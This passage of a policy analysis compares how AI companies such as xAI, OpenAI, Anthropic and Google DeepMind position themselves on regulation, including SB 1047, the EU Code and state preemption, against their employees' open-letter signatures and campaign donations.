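Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. He signed the 2023 pause letter but announced xAI a few months later. He supported SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf notes.

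His company's legal positions are compatible with wanting rules against catastrophes and as few others as possible. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. It also sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by algorithms.

The doubts are about what xAI does internally. If a co-founder rejected the safety testing Musk expected, as Devin Kim alleges in a lawsuit, Musk's warnings may be sincere but have had little effect on the people who built Grok. No court has considered Kim's claims yet.

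Almost nothing is known about what current xAI employees think. None signed the July statement, and none appear among the lab staff who signed the two big international statements of autumn 2025. In 2024 xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed the letter supporting SB 1047, a bill the company also supported.

### Where staff and companies part

Mission Local counted Wiener's campaign donors at three of the labs, which allows a rough comparison between them. The shares below use the July LinkedIn headcounts.

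| Employer | Employees who gave to Wiener | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI | 17 | 0.16% |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 0.04% |

The companies rank in the same order as they do for signatures on the July statement, but the differences are much larger. Some of the gap is unrelated to opinion. Wiener was running in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, while many of DeepMind's researchers live in London. American law also bars foreign citizens from donating to federal campaigns unless they are permanent residents, which rules out many AI researchers. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors have strong opinions, money to spend and, presumably, secure jobs. Colleagues who lack one of these may share the donors' views but not donate.

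Staff and company disagree most clearly at Meta, and at OpenAI over Brockman's political spending. On the main policy questions, OpenAI has moved towards its worried employees since 2024. Some of them signed the SB 1047 letter against the company's wishes, and OpenAI now asks for independent audits itself. The remaining disagreement is largely about urgency, because Altman and Brockman propose limits without saying when they would start, while some of their researchers want a negotiated slowdown soon.

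The companies' public statements on preemption differ from their lobbying. Lehane praises state laws but helped create a group that wants to override them. Amodei wants states to be free to go further, but his company drafted a bill that would have stopped them from doing so in some areas. A general call for regulation places no burden on a company until a legislature acts on it, whereas a preemption clause can remove a state law that already binds the company. A lab's draft bills are therefore probably better evidence of what it wants than its essays.

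Staff at the same company want different things, so no company could satisfy all of them. At OpenAI, the July signers include one person who can imagine needing an indefinite ban on AI development and another who opposes stopping at all. A company that endorses such a text agrees only with the little its signers have in common, so readers can't tell from the endorsement which signers it would side with where they disagree.

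The companies have in one respect gone further than their employees on regulation from outside the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed a European code that hardly any current lab employee has publicly asked for. They had a practical reason to sign, since the AI Act would bind them in Europe anyway. Their leaders still want the United States to be the first to write the rules they favor.
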